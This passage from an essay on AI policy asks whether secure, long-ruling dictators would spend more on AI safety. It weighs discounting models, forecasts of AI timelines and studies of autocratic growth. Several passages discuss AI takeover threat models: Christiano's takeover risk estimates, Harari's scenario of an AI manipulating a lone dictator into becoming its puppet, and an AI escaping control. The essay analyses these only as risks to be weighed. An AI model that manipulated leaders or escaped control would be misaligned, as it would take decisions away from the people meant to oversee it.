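For a catastrophe that would kill former leaders along with everyone else, the relevant exit risk is dying of something else first. The next table uses the same mortality pattern as for the older voter. The chief executive is assumed to be 54, the average age of new chief executives in 2025 according to Fortune (2026). The discount rate is 3% for everyone, because the 10% return that shareholders demand doesn't affect how much an executive wants to stay alive.

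| | Loss 3 years away | 10 years away | 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler aged 72 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| Elected leader aged 50 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Chief executive aged 54 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Citizen aged 40 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

*Weight on a catastrophe that would kill everyone, by age.*

The elected leader's weight at ten years rises from 0.02 to 0.69, while the ruler's rises only from 0.37 to 0.45 because he was already likely to hold power for much of his remaining life. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that half of personalist leaders who are at least 65 and have ruled for twenty years or more die in office. Even 0.45 may be too high, because a dictator who loses power may also lose his life, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya. The ruler would also lose fewer years of life in such a catastrophe, since he would be 82 by then.

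The advantage comes from age, and elected leaders are not always younger than dictators. American voters chose a 78-year-old president in 2024, and on the same assumptions an 80-year-old has a ten-year weight of 0.27. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016) counted 55 dictatorships, 11 of them led by someone aged 69 or over. A 40-year-old dictator would have the same weights as the citizen, leaving aside the risk of being killed in a coup.

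Many AI catastrophes would fall between the two cases. A ruler would lose revenue and reputation in a disaster that wrecked his country's economy, but a former president would suffer much less from it. Love of children and grandchildren gives everyone the same reason to care about deadly disasters further in the future, whatever office they hold. The case for the secure dictator is therefore strongest for catastrophes that would ruin a government without killing its former leaders, and weakest for human extinction, which the most worried researchers want to prevent.

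### How far away is the danger?

Forecasts of when AI might become dangerous range from next year to the second half of the century. The later end of that range comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions). The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

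The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates estimate when AI will gain an ability, and a catastrophe could come earlier, later or never. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, did not require a system that could do every office job. The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. It expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would be ones that take a human expert between three and four hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured just over three hours for an Anthropic model.

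Paul Christiano gave a much more urgent warning in November 2026, when he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and anyone who tries to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, and saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

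Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His figures are one person's judgement, though he knows the technology well and his position gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate. He and the panel also answered different questions, and the panel finished its survey before the Hugging Face attack and before the hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems that he gave as one reason for his view.

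If the panel's median is right and a catastrophe comes with AGI in 2050, it is about 24 years away. At the second table's rates, the entrenched ruler would give it a weight of 0.09, the citizen 0.43, and the elected leader and the chief executive almost nothing. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the 50-year-old elected leader would give it 0.33 and the 72-year-old ruler 0.04. In either case, the ruler has little reason to act. If Christiano is right, a takeover in the coming year would be about six months away on average. The ruler would then give it a weight of 0.95 and the elected leader 0.82, so their different horizons would hardly affect how much they should spend to prevent it.

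Most leaders don't know which forecast to believe, so they should average the weights for the possible dates, as they would for an unknown exit risk. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to come in three years or in thirty. The entrenched ruler's average weight is 0.40 and the elected leader's is 0.15, a ratio of about 2.6. Using the average date, sixteen and a half years away, would give a ratio of about 140. Nearly all of both averages comes from the early date, so as long as there is a serious chance that the danger is close, the ruler's advantage stays modest, near its level for a danger three years away.

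### Would an AI find a dictator easier to capture?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives dictators a different reason to fear AI in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*. He argues that an AI could take over a dictatorship much more easily than a democracy. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". Harari adds that Roman emperors and Soviet premiers were always in danger from their own subordinates, and that a dictator who hands too much power to AI could become its puppet.

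The argument about centres of power has some merit. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking control of any one institution and needs three of them. If the three attempts are independent, its chance of success is 0.1%, compared with 10% against a lone dictator. But if the president's office, the courts and the newspapers all rely on the same company's model, a hidden flaw in that model could compromise all three at once. Separate institutions also wouldn't help much against the kind of takeover Christiano describes, in which the AI systems are too powerful for any government to stop. Harari is discussing a different scenario, and says in the same interview that a computer deciding to kill everyone is extremely unlikely.

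His historical point fits new dictators better than entrenched ones. Coups removed only 10% of the leaders in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data who had ruled for twenty years or more. The Soviet record is similar. Insiders removed Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Nikita Khrushchev after nine, while Joseph Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev died in office after 26 and 18 years. The rulers with the longest horizons therefore seem to have the least to fear from their subordinates. But this may not carry over to AI. If Melnick and colleagues are right, an old dictator's supporters are loyal because they expect to keep sharing the benefits of his rule. An AI adviser might have no such interest in keeping him in power.

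Harari may be right that dictators have a larger stake in AI, but that would not give them longer horizons. The danger of capture would shorten a dictator's horizon, because he would be less likely to still be in power when a later loss comes. If it added five percentage points to the entrenched ruler's exit risk, his weight on any other loss ten years away would fall from 0.37 to 0.22.

He would still give up a good deal to remove the danger. If he discounts the future by 10% a year, staying in power is worth ten times what he gains from one year of it. If the danger raises that rate to 15%, staying in power is worth only 6.7 times as much as one year, so he would give up as much as a third of the value of his remaining rule to be safe from capture. For the average autocrat, the same calculation gives a fifth. A long horizon gives a ruler more to lose, but most of what he is protecting is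 his power over the next few years. He could protect much of it by keeping AI away from his guards and ministries, but that would not stop a system in another country from escaping control.

A dictator also has to know about the threat before he can respond to it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that long-serving personalist leaders surround themselves with "yes men" and so lack good information. An AI that told such a ruler what he wanted to hear would behave much like his staff, and he might have nobody willing to warn him about it.

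## Would a patient ruler pay for safer AI or for faster AI?

A patient ruler gives more weight to a distant AI catastrophe, but also to the decades of revenue, military strength and control over his subjects that AI might bring him. Patience could therefore lead him to spend on safer AI or faster AI. His choice depends on how much risk a delay would remove, what he would lose by waiting, and when he would lose it.

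Suppose a ruler can delay launching a powerful new AI system for a few months of safety work. Launching it carries some risk of an immediate catastrophe that would end his rule. If being in power is worth 40 a year, his remaining rule is worth 400 at the entrenched ruler's combined rate of 10% and 200 at the average autocrat's 20%. Safety work that cuts this risk by five percentage points is then worth 20 to the entrenched ruler and 10 to the average autocrat.

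If the delay immediately costs 15 in lost revenue, only the entrenched ruler will wait. But the delay might instead cost nothing at first and let a foreign rival build a lasting lead, which costs the ruler 8 a year from the tenth year onwards. The entrenched ruler values that loss at about 29 and the average autocrat at about 5, so in this case the entrenched ruler launches at once and the average autocrat waits.

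| What the delay costs | Entrenched ruler | Average autocrat |
|---|---|---|
| 15 now | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 8 a year from the tenth year | 7.4 points | 2.7 points |

*Cut in the risk of an immediate catastrophe that each ruler needs before he will wait.*

If the catastrophe also would not come until the tenth year, both rulers would need the same 20-point cut in risk to accept losing 8 a year. Patience makes a ruler more careful only when the catastrophe would come later than the losses from avoiding it.

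### How much risk is growth worth?

The time horizon also cancels out in a model by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society has to decide when to switch it off. Another year is worth the risk as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

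Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6, below the 10 on the right. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. The discount rate is on neither side because it scales the lives at risk and the extra consumption by the same amount.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, at a rate economists often assume, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous,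 the right side falls to 5 and nobody should switch it on. Jones calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up", so only the pattern matters.

Jones adds that rich people should accept less risk than poor people, because extra consumption benefits them less. By that reasoning, a dictator who is already rich has little to gain from faster growth. He may have more to gain from military dominance or a longer life.

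Jones's second model accounts for longer lives. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of extinction, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. If we assume that extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, that risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, it rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer and society can weigh them directly against the risk of dying.

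Jones then gives the future more weight, in a version where a successful AI makes consumption unlimited at once.

| Highest extinction risk worth taking | Usual discounting | Much less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| AI only makes people richer | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| AI also halves the death rate | 30% | 91% |

Patience makes society accept less risk in the first row but far more in the second. The 91% follows from the discount rates. After allowing for births and deaths, society discounts the future at 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. That makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much, so society would accept a one-in-eleven chance of surviving to enjoy it. The 91% is so high because the discount rates are so low, and because Jones adds up everyone's welfare, including that of people not yet born. A selfish ruler would count only his own welfare, but he could also gain wealth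 and a longer life.

### Old rulers and early medicine

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that if the launch goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Someone who only wants to maximise their expected years of life should then prefer an immediate launch to none, as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%.

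People could also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting lowers the risk, but some of those who wait will die first. Bostrom's formula for the best wait in years is:

wait = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* is the yearly death rate now, and *n* is the death rate after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, someone with 40 years to live should wait 9.4 years before launch, when the risk will have fallen to 19%.

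A 72-year-old ruler has about 12 years left. Under the formula, he should wait only 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 44%. If the risk started at 20%, he should not wait at all, whereas the person with 40 years left should wait eight months. Bostrom draws the same general conclusion, that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

If this ruler is patient by temperament, he should hurry even more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3 for someone with 40 years left, and from 1.3 years to 2.7 for the old ruler, because most of the extra life lies centuries ahead and counts for less. The effect reverses if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life today, since impatient people want that improvement soon.

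A ruler who cares more about years in power than years of life has a similar incentive. Half of the long-serving older rulers in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data died in office, so a cure for ageing might cut the entrenched ruler's yearly exit risk from 7% to 3.5%. His remaining rule would then be worth 15.4 times as much to him as one year in power, instead of 10 times, and he would accept up to a 35% risk of losing everything to get the cure. If he discounted future years only for his exit risk, he would accept up to 50%.

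Some rulers of that age do think about living longer. In September 2025, an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150, as Reuters' *Hot Mic Picks Up Putin, Xi Discussing Organ Transplants, Immortality* (2025) reports. In the translation that Pattillo (2025) quotes in National Geographic, Putin predicted constant transplants and perhaps "even achieving immortality". Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) notes that transplants are unlikely to achieve this, because ageing affects the whole body. Putin had already taken a growing interest in slowing ageing, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025).

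Neither man mentioned AI in the reported remarks, and a conversation at a parade is poor evidence of national policy. A ruler who wants to live to 150 could also fund ordinary medical research. Bostrom finds that if an effective treatment for ageing came before superintelligence, the best launch date could be much later, because people would be less likely to die while waiting. A ruler who had such a treatment might become more careful with AI.

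Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, and does not recommend any particular policy on this basis. He notes that an old person who loves a grandchild may prefer a later AI launch, and a young person who loves a grandparent may prefer an earlier one, so age doesn't determine which a person prefers. Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician who fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent".

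Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the old ruler has good reason to pay for safety research. If more funding cut the risk by half each year instead of by a tenth, his best waiting time before launch would rise from 1.3 years to 2.2, and the risk at launch would fall from 44% to 11%. Because he is short of time but not money, one would expect an ageing dictator who wanted superintelligence in his lifetime to fund safety researchers generously and refuse any long pause.

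### Would selfish people pay for safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

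In the main version of the model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The model assumes that people care only about their own lives, but they should still spend 15.8% of national output each year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If they also cared modestly about a future generation the same size as their own, they should spend 29.5%.

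Jones also varied these assumptions at random across ten million simulations, still assuming no concern for future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American output at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

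In Jones's model, a more distant catastrophe justifies spending less each year but more in total. If the catastrophe is five years away, the optimal spending is 16.9% of output a year, which adds up to about 85% of one year's output. If it is twenty years away, the yearly share falls to 10.2% and the total rises to about two years' output.

If Jones is roughly right, short time horizons alone can't explain why governments spend so little. In the main version of the model, the first dollar of spending yields about three dollars of benefit, so spending nothing would make sense only if people valued their future at less than a third of what Jones assumes. A leader who thought only about staying in office could easily value the future less than that, but this catastrophe would kill the leader too, whether or not they were still in office.

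*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives another reason for low spending. The risk of extinction is a reason to discount the future, so the more likely people think extinction is, the less they will invest in avoiding it. This effect is probably small at the risks Jones considers, because a 1% risk over ten years adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly discount rate.

A simpler explanation is that leaders don't believe the risk is as high as 1%, or don't know of any safety work worth that much money. Jones also models a whole society deciding together, whereas a small country acting alone gets less for its money. If its output is a twentieth of what Jones assumes, each percentage point of output it spends buys about a twentieth as much safety, so the benefit from its first dollar falls from three dollars to 15 cents. The country should then spend nothing, even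 if its ruler valued the future five times as highly.

### Fear of a foreign lead

Rivalry gives even a powerful country a reason to cut safety. Suppose a ruler believes that racing ahead carries a 10% risk of losing control of AI, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that a foreign rival gains a decisive lead and brings him down. The entrenched ruler's expected loss is 40 if he races and 80 if he holds back. The average autocrat's is 20 if he races and 40 if he holds back. Each would race however long he expected to rule, because he would lose the same remaining years in power in either disaster.

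A longer horizon makes a ruler a little more willing to hold back if the rival is the more immediate threat, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes. In its model, a state's security depends on its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A state that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure at once, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. If loss of control would come ten years after the race, the entrenched ruler would hold back only if racing made it at least 54% likely. The average autocrat would race even if doing so made loss of control certain.

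Officials might reason with numbers like these invented ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats Putin's remark that "whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world" as typical of the thinking that puts speed before control. It also cites research on the nuclear arms race, in which governments tested and deployed weapons without properly assessing the risks.

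In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to the opponent's last move. Their general attitude to risk alone did not explain their choices. The experiment was a simple game and its participants were not heads of state, but the result suggests that a ruler's position in the race could matter as much as his patience.

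### When rivals share the same fear

Loss of control would harm both sides, which gives rivals a reason to hold back together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. In a simplified version, two equally matched states each have an even chance of winning if both pause, and a state that races alone is sure to win unless the catastrophe happens. A state then gains by breaking the pause only if the catastrophe would be less than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good.

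Above that threshold, a mutual pause is in each state's own interest, but each has to trust the other to pause. If its rival keeps racing, a state that pauses gives up its chance of winning and remains exposed to the rival's mistakes. Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and that the trailing state may race even if the leader pauses.

Their model doesn't include a time horizon, but a ruler's age and attachments could affect how he weighs winning against catastrophe. An old ruler who expects superintelligence to give him decades more life will value winning more, while a ruler who wants his children to inherit the country will see catastrophe as worse.

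Patience encourages restraint in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race if that risk is low and keep to a pace that safety research can match if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A lower discount rate makes restraint possible under more conditions, because patient firms put more value on the future profits that a disaster would destroy.

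Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, though, a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business. A ruler who thinks a rival's lead would destroy him has much more to fear from holding back, so patience may restrain him less than it restrains a firm.

Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres are idle. A dictator would especially need the inspectors, because foreign governments have no more reason to trust his promises than his own subjects do.

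## Do long-serving rulers invest more for the long run?

Olson's theory predicts that a dictator will treat his country's economy better the longer he expects to rule it. Researchers can't observe that expectation, so they use proxies such as the years he has already served, his age, or whether his father ruled before him. Growth tends to be faster under dictators who inherited power and slower under old ones, as Olson would expect, but the evidence on years served is mixed.

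### Years in power and property rights

Olson helped to test the theory in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996), which tested whether property is safer under dictators who have ruled for longer. As in the mill example, leaving property alone is a sign of patience. The study used six indicators, with data from between 1969 and 1990. One was the share of a country's money held in banks, since people who fear confiscation prefer cash. The others were two sets of risk ratings that firms sell to foreign investors, bankers' ratings of the risk of government default, inflation, and the black-market premium on foreign currency.

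In a comparison of whole reigns that allowed for differences in income, all six indicators were better under dictators who had lasted longer. Three of the differences were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. Within countries over time, five of the six indicators improved significantly as a dictator's years in power increased. The improvement occurred mostly under dictators with no effective legislature to restrain them.

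An elected leader's years in office made much less difference, and within countries only the default rating improved significantly. Olson's theory predicts this weak effect, because courts protect property in a democracy whoever is in charge. The age of the democracy seemed to matter more. At the same income, a democracy that had lasted 25 years would be expected to do better on four of the six indicators than a dictator who had ruled for 25 years. After only two years, the dictator would be expected to do better on four. These results suggest that security makes dictators more patient, but not that a secure dictator is more patient than an established democracy.

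Other studies have reached conflicting results. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) cite work by Holcombe and Boudreaux that links an autocrat's longer tenure to better institutions, and work by Besley and Ghatak that found property less secure where governments changed less often. Polishchuk and Syunyaev also warn against using economic growth to settle the question. Coups and revolutions themselves damage the economy, so a country may grow faster under a secure dictator even if he invests no more than an insecure one would.

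### Years served are not years expected

Long service is some evidence that a ruler will stay in power for a long time. Clague and colleagues calculate that between 1948 and 1982 the chance of a coup attempt was 32% in a ruler's first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after his sixth. Their explanation is that an officer obeys a dictator because he expects other officers to obey, and that this expectation grows stronger the longer the dictator stays.

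But the average risk would fall even if no dictator ever became safer. Suppose half of new dictators have a 10% risk of exit each year, the other half have a 40% risk, and neither risk ever changes. The average risk starts at 25%. After five years, almost nine in ten of those still in power come from the safer half, so the average is about 13.5%. If the safer dictators are simply more capable, they may also run the economy better, and long reigns would then be correlated with secure property for reasons unrelated to patience.

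Clague and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the eventual length of each dictator's reign, as a stand-in for ability. Years served so far still had the expected effect on five of the six indicators. This is reassuring, although the length of a reign is an imperfect measure of ability because it also depends on luck.

Good policy may also keep dictators in power, which is harder to rule out. If it does, a dictator's tenure next year should explain property rights this year better than his tenure last year does. Clague and colleagues found no clear difference, but the test is weak because tenure rises by exactly one each year until the dictator falls. They also predicted each dictator's tenure from his age when he took power and how long his predecessor had ruled, neither of which his policies can change. When they used predicted tenure instead of actual tenure, only inflation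 still showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and the share of money in banks showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The two facts predicted tenure poorly, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but it leaves the direction of cause and effect open.

Old age also makes years served a misleading measure of a ruler's time horizon. Suppose a dictator takes power at 45, and his yearly risk of losing it to a coup or revolt falls from 20% at first to 8% after ten years and 4% after thirty. With the mortality pattern used earlier, his total yearly risk of leaving power, including by death, is about 20% at the start, 9% after ten years, 8% after thirty and 14% after forty. Anyone who measured his horizon by years served would judge him most patient at 85, even though his risk of leaving is then well above what it was at 55.

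Clague and colleagues reply that death limits old rulers less than it may seem to, since even an 80-year-old American man has more than five years left on average. They also give each additional year of a dictator's rule less weight than the one before, which reduces the influence of very long reigns. But five years is a short horizon, and the ruler who seized the mill also expected to last that long.

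### Heirs and ageing rulers

Inherited power is a more direct test of Olson's argument about dynasties. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2017) compares economic growth under hereditary and other leaders, using data on 2,097 leaders of 197 countries between 1874 and 2004. It counts a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also been head of state, which was true of 6.4% of the leaders. The comparison separates countries where institutions such as courts and legislatures placed strong limits on the leader from those where the limits were weaker.

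| | Hereditary leader | Other leader |
|---|---|---|
| Weak limits on the leader | 1.92% | 0.89% |
| Strong limits on the leader | 1.50% | 1.94% |

*Average yearly economic growth during a leader's time in office.*

Under weak limits, hereditary leaders presided over growth about one percentage point faster than other leaders did. The gap widens to 1.8 points after adjusting for differences between countries and years and for income at the start of the reign. For the period after 1960, it is about 0.9 points. Under strong limits, the difference between hereditary and other leaders is not statistically significant. Where a dynasty seems to help, it only brings growth up to about the level that countries with strong limits reach without one.

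Some evidence suggests that hereditary rulers invest more, too. Where limits on leaders' power were weak, investors rated roads, ports and communications about 0.05 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, under hereditary leaders. But Besley and Reynal-Querol found that hereditary rule had no significant effect on a range of other policy outcomes.

Besley and Reynal-Querol's explanation differs from Olson's. In their model, a ruler governs well because powerful supporters will let his child succeed him only if he does. A dictator secure enough to hand power to his son however badly he governed would not have this incentive. The records fit this account. When growth over the previous five years was one percentage point lower, the yearly chance that a dynasty would lose power was 2.6 points higher, compared with an average of 4.7%. But this also means that growth helps dynasties survive, so part of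 the link between hereditary rule and growth may exist because growth keeps dynasties in power. Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

Old age should have the opposite effect from an heir, and it seems to. In *No Country for Old Men*, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2011) model a dictator who spreads his country's resources over the years he expects to rule. When his risk of death or overthrow rises, he leaves less for later and growth slows. They found support for this in data on dictators from 116 countries, after allowing for lasting differences between individual dictators, so the slowdown is not just a sign that countries with old dictators have worse ones. The result also holds after accounting for the dictators' tenure. This is good evidence for Olson's mechanism, but it also suggests that many of the dictators people consider secure invest less for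 the long run, because most of them have grown old in office.

Time horizons may also affect how dictators use foreign aid. *To invest or insure?* (Wright 2008) studied dictatorships in 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001. Countries that received aid tended to grow faster if their dictators had long time horizons and more slowly if they had short ones. Wright argues that a dictator who expects to fall soon spends the money on repression, on paying off opponents, and on personal wealth that he can keep if he loses power. But donors may also have given more to stable governments whose economies were likely to grow anyway. Aid is also an easy test of patience, because the dictator did not have to raise the money. A long horizon might make him spend a grant well without making him willing to delay a profitable AI system.

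### What happens as a reign goes on

Long rule seems to have harmed economies and democratic institutions in Africa and the Near East. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, used yearly data on 58 countries from 1960 to 2009. Each additional year a ruler stayed in office was associated with 0.13 percentage points less growth, or 2.6 points after twenty years. Average growth in these countries was only about 1.6% a year. Inflation also rose with years in office, and democratic institutions weakened by about one point on a 21-point scale after 20 to 25 years. The effect on growth was smaller when Latin America was included, at 0.09 points for each year in office.

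Papaioannou and van Zanden offer two explanations for the decline. The ruler's time horizon may shrink as he ages, so he starts to plunder the country he once looked after. Or he may know less and less about what is happening because he is surrounded by "yes men". An heir or a longer life could lengthen his horizon again but would not make his ministers more honest. Papaioannou and van Zanden do not establish which explanation accounts for more of the decline.

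Their findings seem to contradict those of Clague and colleagues, who found that inflation fell as dictators stayed longer. Both results could be right if rulers improve at first and then get worse. Clague and colleagues measured tenure on a scale that gives most weight to the early years, when a new ruler is still securing his position. Papaioannou and van Zanden counted every year equally, so the late years had more influence on their results. They suspect that dictators do follow this pattern, but they could not estimate the early and late effects together with their data.

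A similar conflict arises with Besley and Reynal-Querol, who found that average growth was about half a percentage point higher under leaders who served ten years longer. They compared whole reigns, and successful reigns tend to last. Growth can be higher in long reigns than in short ones and still fall during each long reign.

Some of the decline may come from the way reigns end. If a recession topples a ruler, the bad years come at the end of his reign and the recovery at the start of his successor's. Long service would then look harmful even if it had no effect on policy.

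Papaioannou and van Zanden found the decline in growth mainly in young states, most of which gained independence in the 1960s. Growth did not clearly fall with a ruler's years in office in states with a long history or in oil producers. The results may therefore be a poor guide to China, an old state with far more capacity to develop AI than any country in their sample.

False statistics could distort any study that relies on growth figures. A dictator can put pressure on the officials who calculate national income, and one who has ruled for decades has had time to appoint compliant ones. If long-serving rulers exaggerate growth more than new ones do, Papaioannou and van Zanden underestimated the decline they found, and Wright may have overestimated the benefits of long horizons. The advantage of hereditary rulers would be harder to fake, because creating a gap of one percentage point in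 annual growth over twenty years would require them to end up overstating their countries' incomes by about 22% more than other rulers did. Clague and colleagues' results are less exposed, because dictators have little control over investors' ratings or the black-market price of dollars.

### One ruler or a ruling party

The case for the secure dictator depends partly on his power to act without anyone's approval. Autocracies in which one person holds that power have the worst record on growth. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares these personalist regimes with autocracies in which a party, an army command or another institution limits the leader. Across 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country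 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

Blattman and colleagues then studied countries that changed from one type of regime to another. They allowed for recent changes in income, because regimes often fall during recessions. In the analyses that found a penalty, moving from democracy to personalist rule reduced national income by about 1% in the first year. Institutionalised autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies in any of the analyses.

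However, the penalty was statistically significant in only three of their seven main comparisons. The comparisons used six measures of personalist rule, which often disagree about which regimes count. For example, only some classify Mao's China as personalist. Blattman and colleagues draw the safest conclusion, that where autocracy appears to slow growth, personalist regimes account for the slowdown. They also found no consistent sign that these regimes under-report their income, which could have created the penalty artificially. Controlling for the leader's tenure made little difference, so the penalty does not simply reflect how long personalist rulers have served.

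The reasons for the penalty are less clear. When Blattman and colleagues measured personalism by the leader's control of political offices and independence from the party and the army, personalist regimes had less private investment than other autocracies but no less public investment. This fits Olson's point that a dictator can't make a binding promise to leave private property alone. A personalist ruler might therefore spend as much public money on AI safety as a ruling party would. But when they measured personalism by how few institutions could block the leader's decisions, personalist regimes had fewer children in school and higher child mortality, which suggests that the state itself neglected long-term spending.

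A ruling party can have a longer time horizon than any of its leaders, which may be an advantage. Clague and colleagues give the example of Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, where each president served a single six-year term but the party expected to stay in power far longer. They measured how long individual dictators had held power and how long a ruling party or family had, and longer tenure on either measure was associated with more secure property.

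Papaioannou and van Zanden's results are harder to reconcile with this picture. They found that growth fell faster with a leader's years in office in single-party regimes than in any other type of regime. The two findings may be compatible, since single-party regimes can have decent growth on average and still do worse under a leader who stays too long. One man can also control a country with only one legal party, and such hybrids count as personalist under one of Blattman and colleagues' measures. In either case, a party lengthens the government's time horizon only if it can replace its leader.

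Secure leaders seem less willing to accept limits of this kind. *Resilient Leaders and Institutional Reform* (Besley, Persson and Reynal-Querol, 2016) measures security by whether a leader held power until he died and whether natural disasters had recently struck during his rule. Both measures were associated with lower leader turnover and a lower chance that the country would adopt strong limits on executive power. A secure dictator might therefore protect his country while he rules, but he is less likely to leave behind institutions that would make his successor do the same.

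### Do autocracies serve the long term better than democracies?

Most of these studies compare how well different dictators govern. The most direct comparison between dictatorships and democracies is *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, by the economists Emanuele Millemaci, Fabio Monteforte and Jonathan Temple. They covered more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019 and scored each government in each decade on what they call long-term benevolence. The score combines six ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a project that collects experts' judgements of political systems. It is calculated from what the six ratings have in common, which accounts for about two thirds of their variation.

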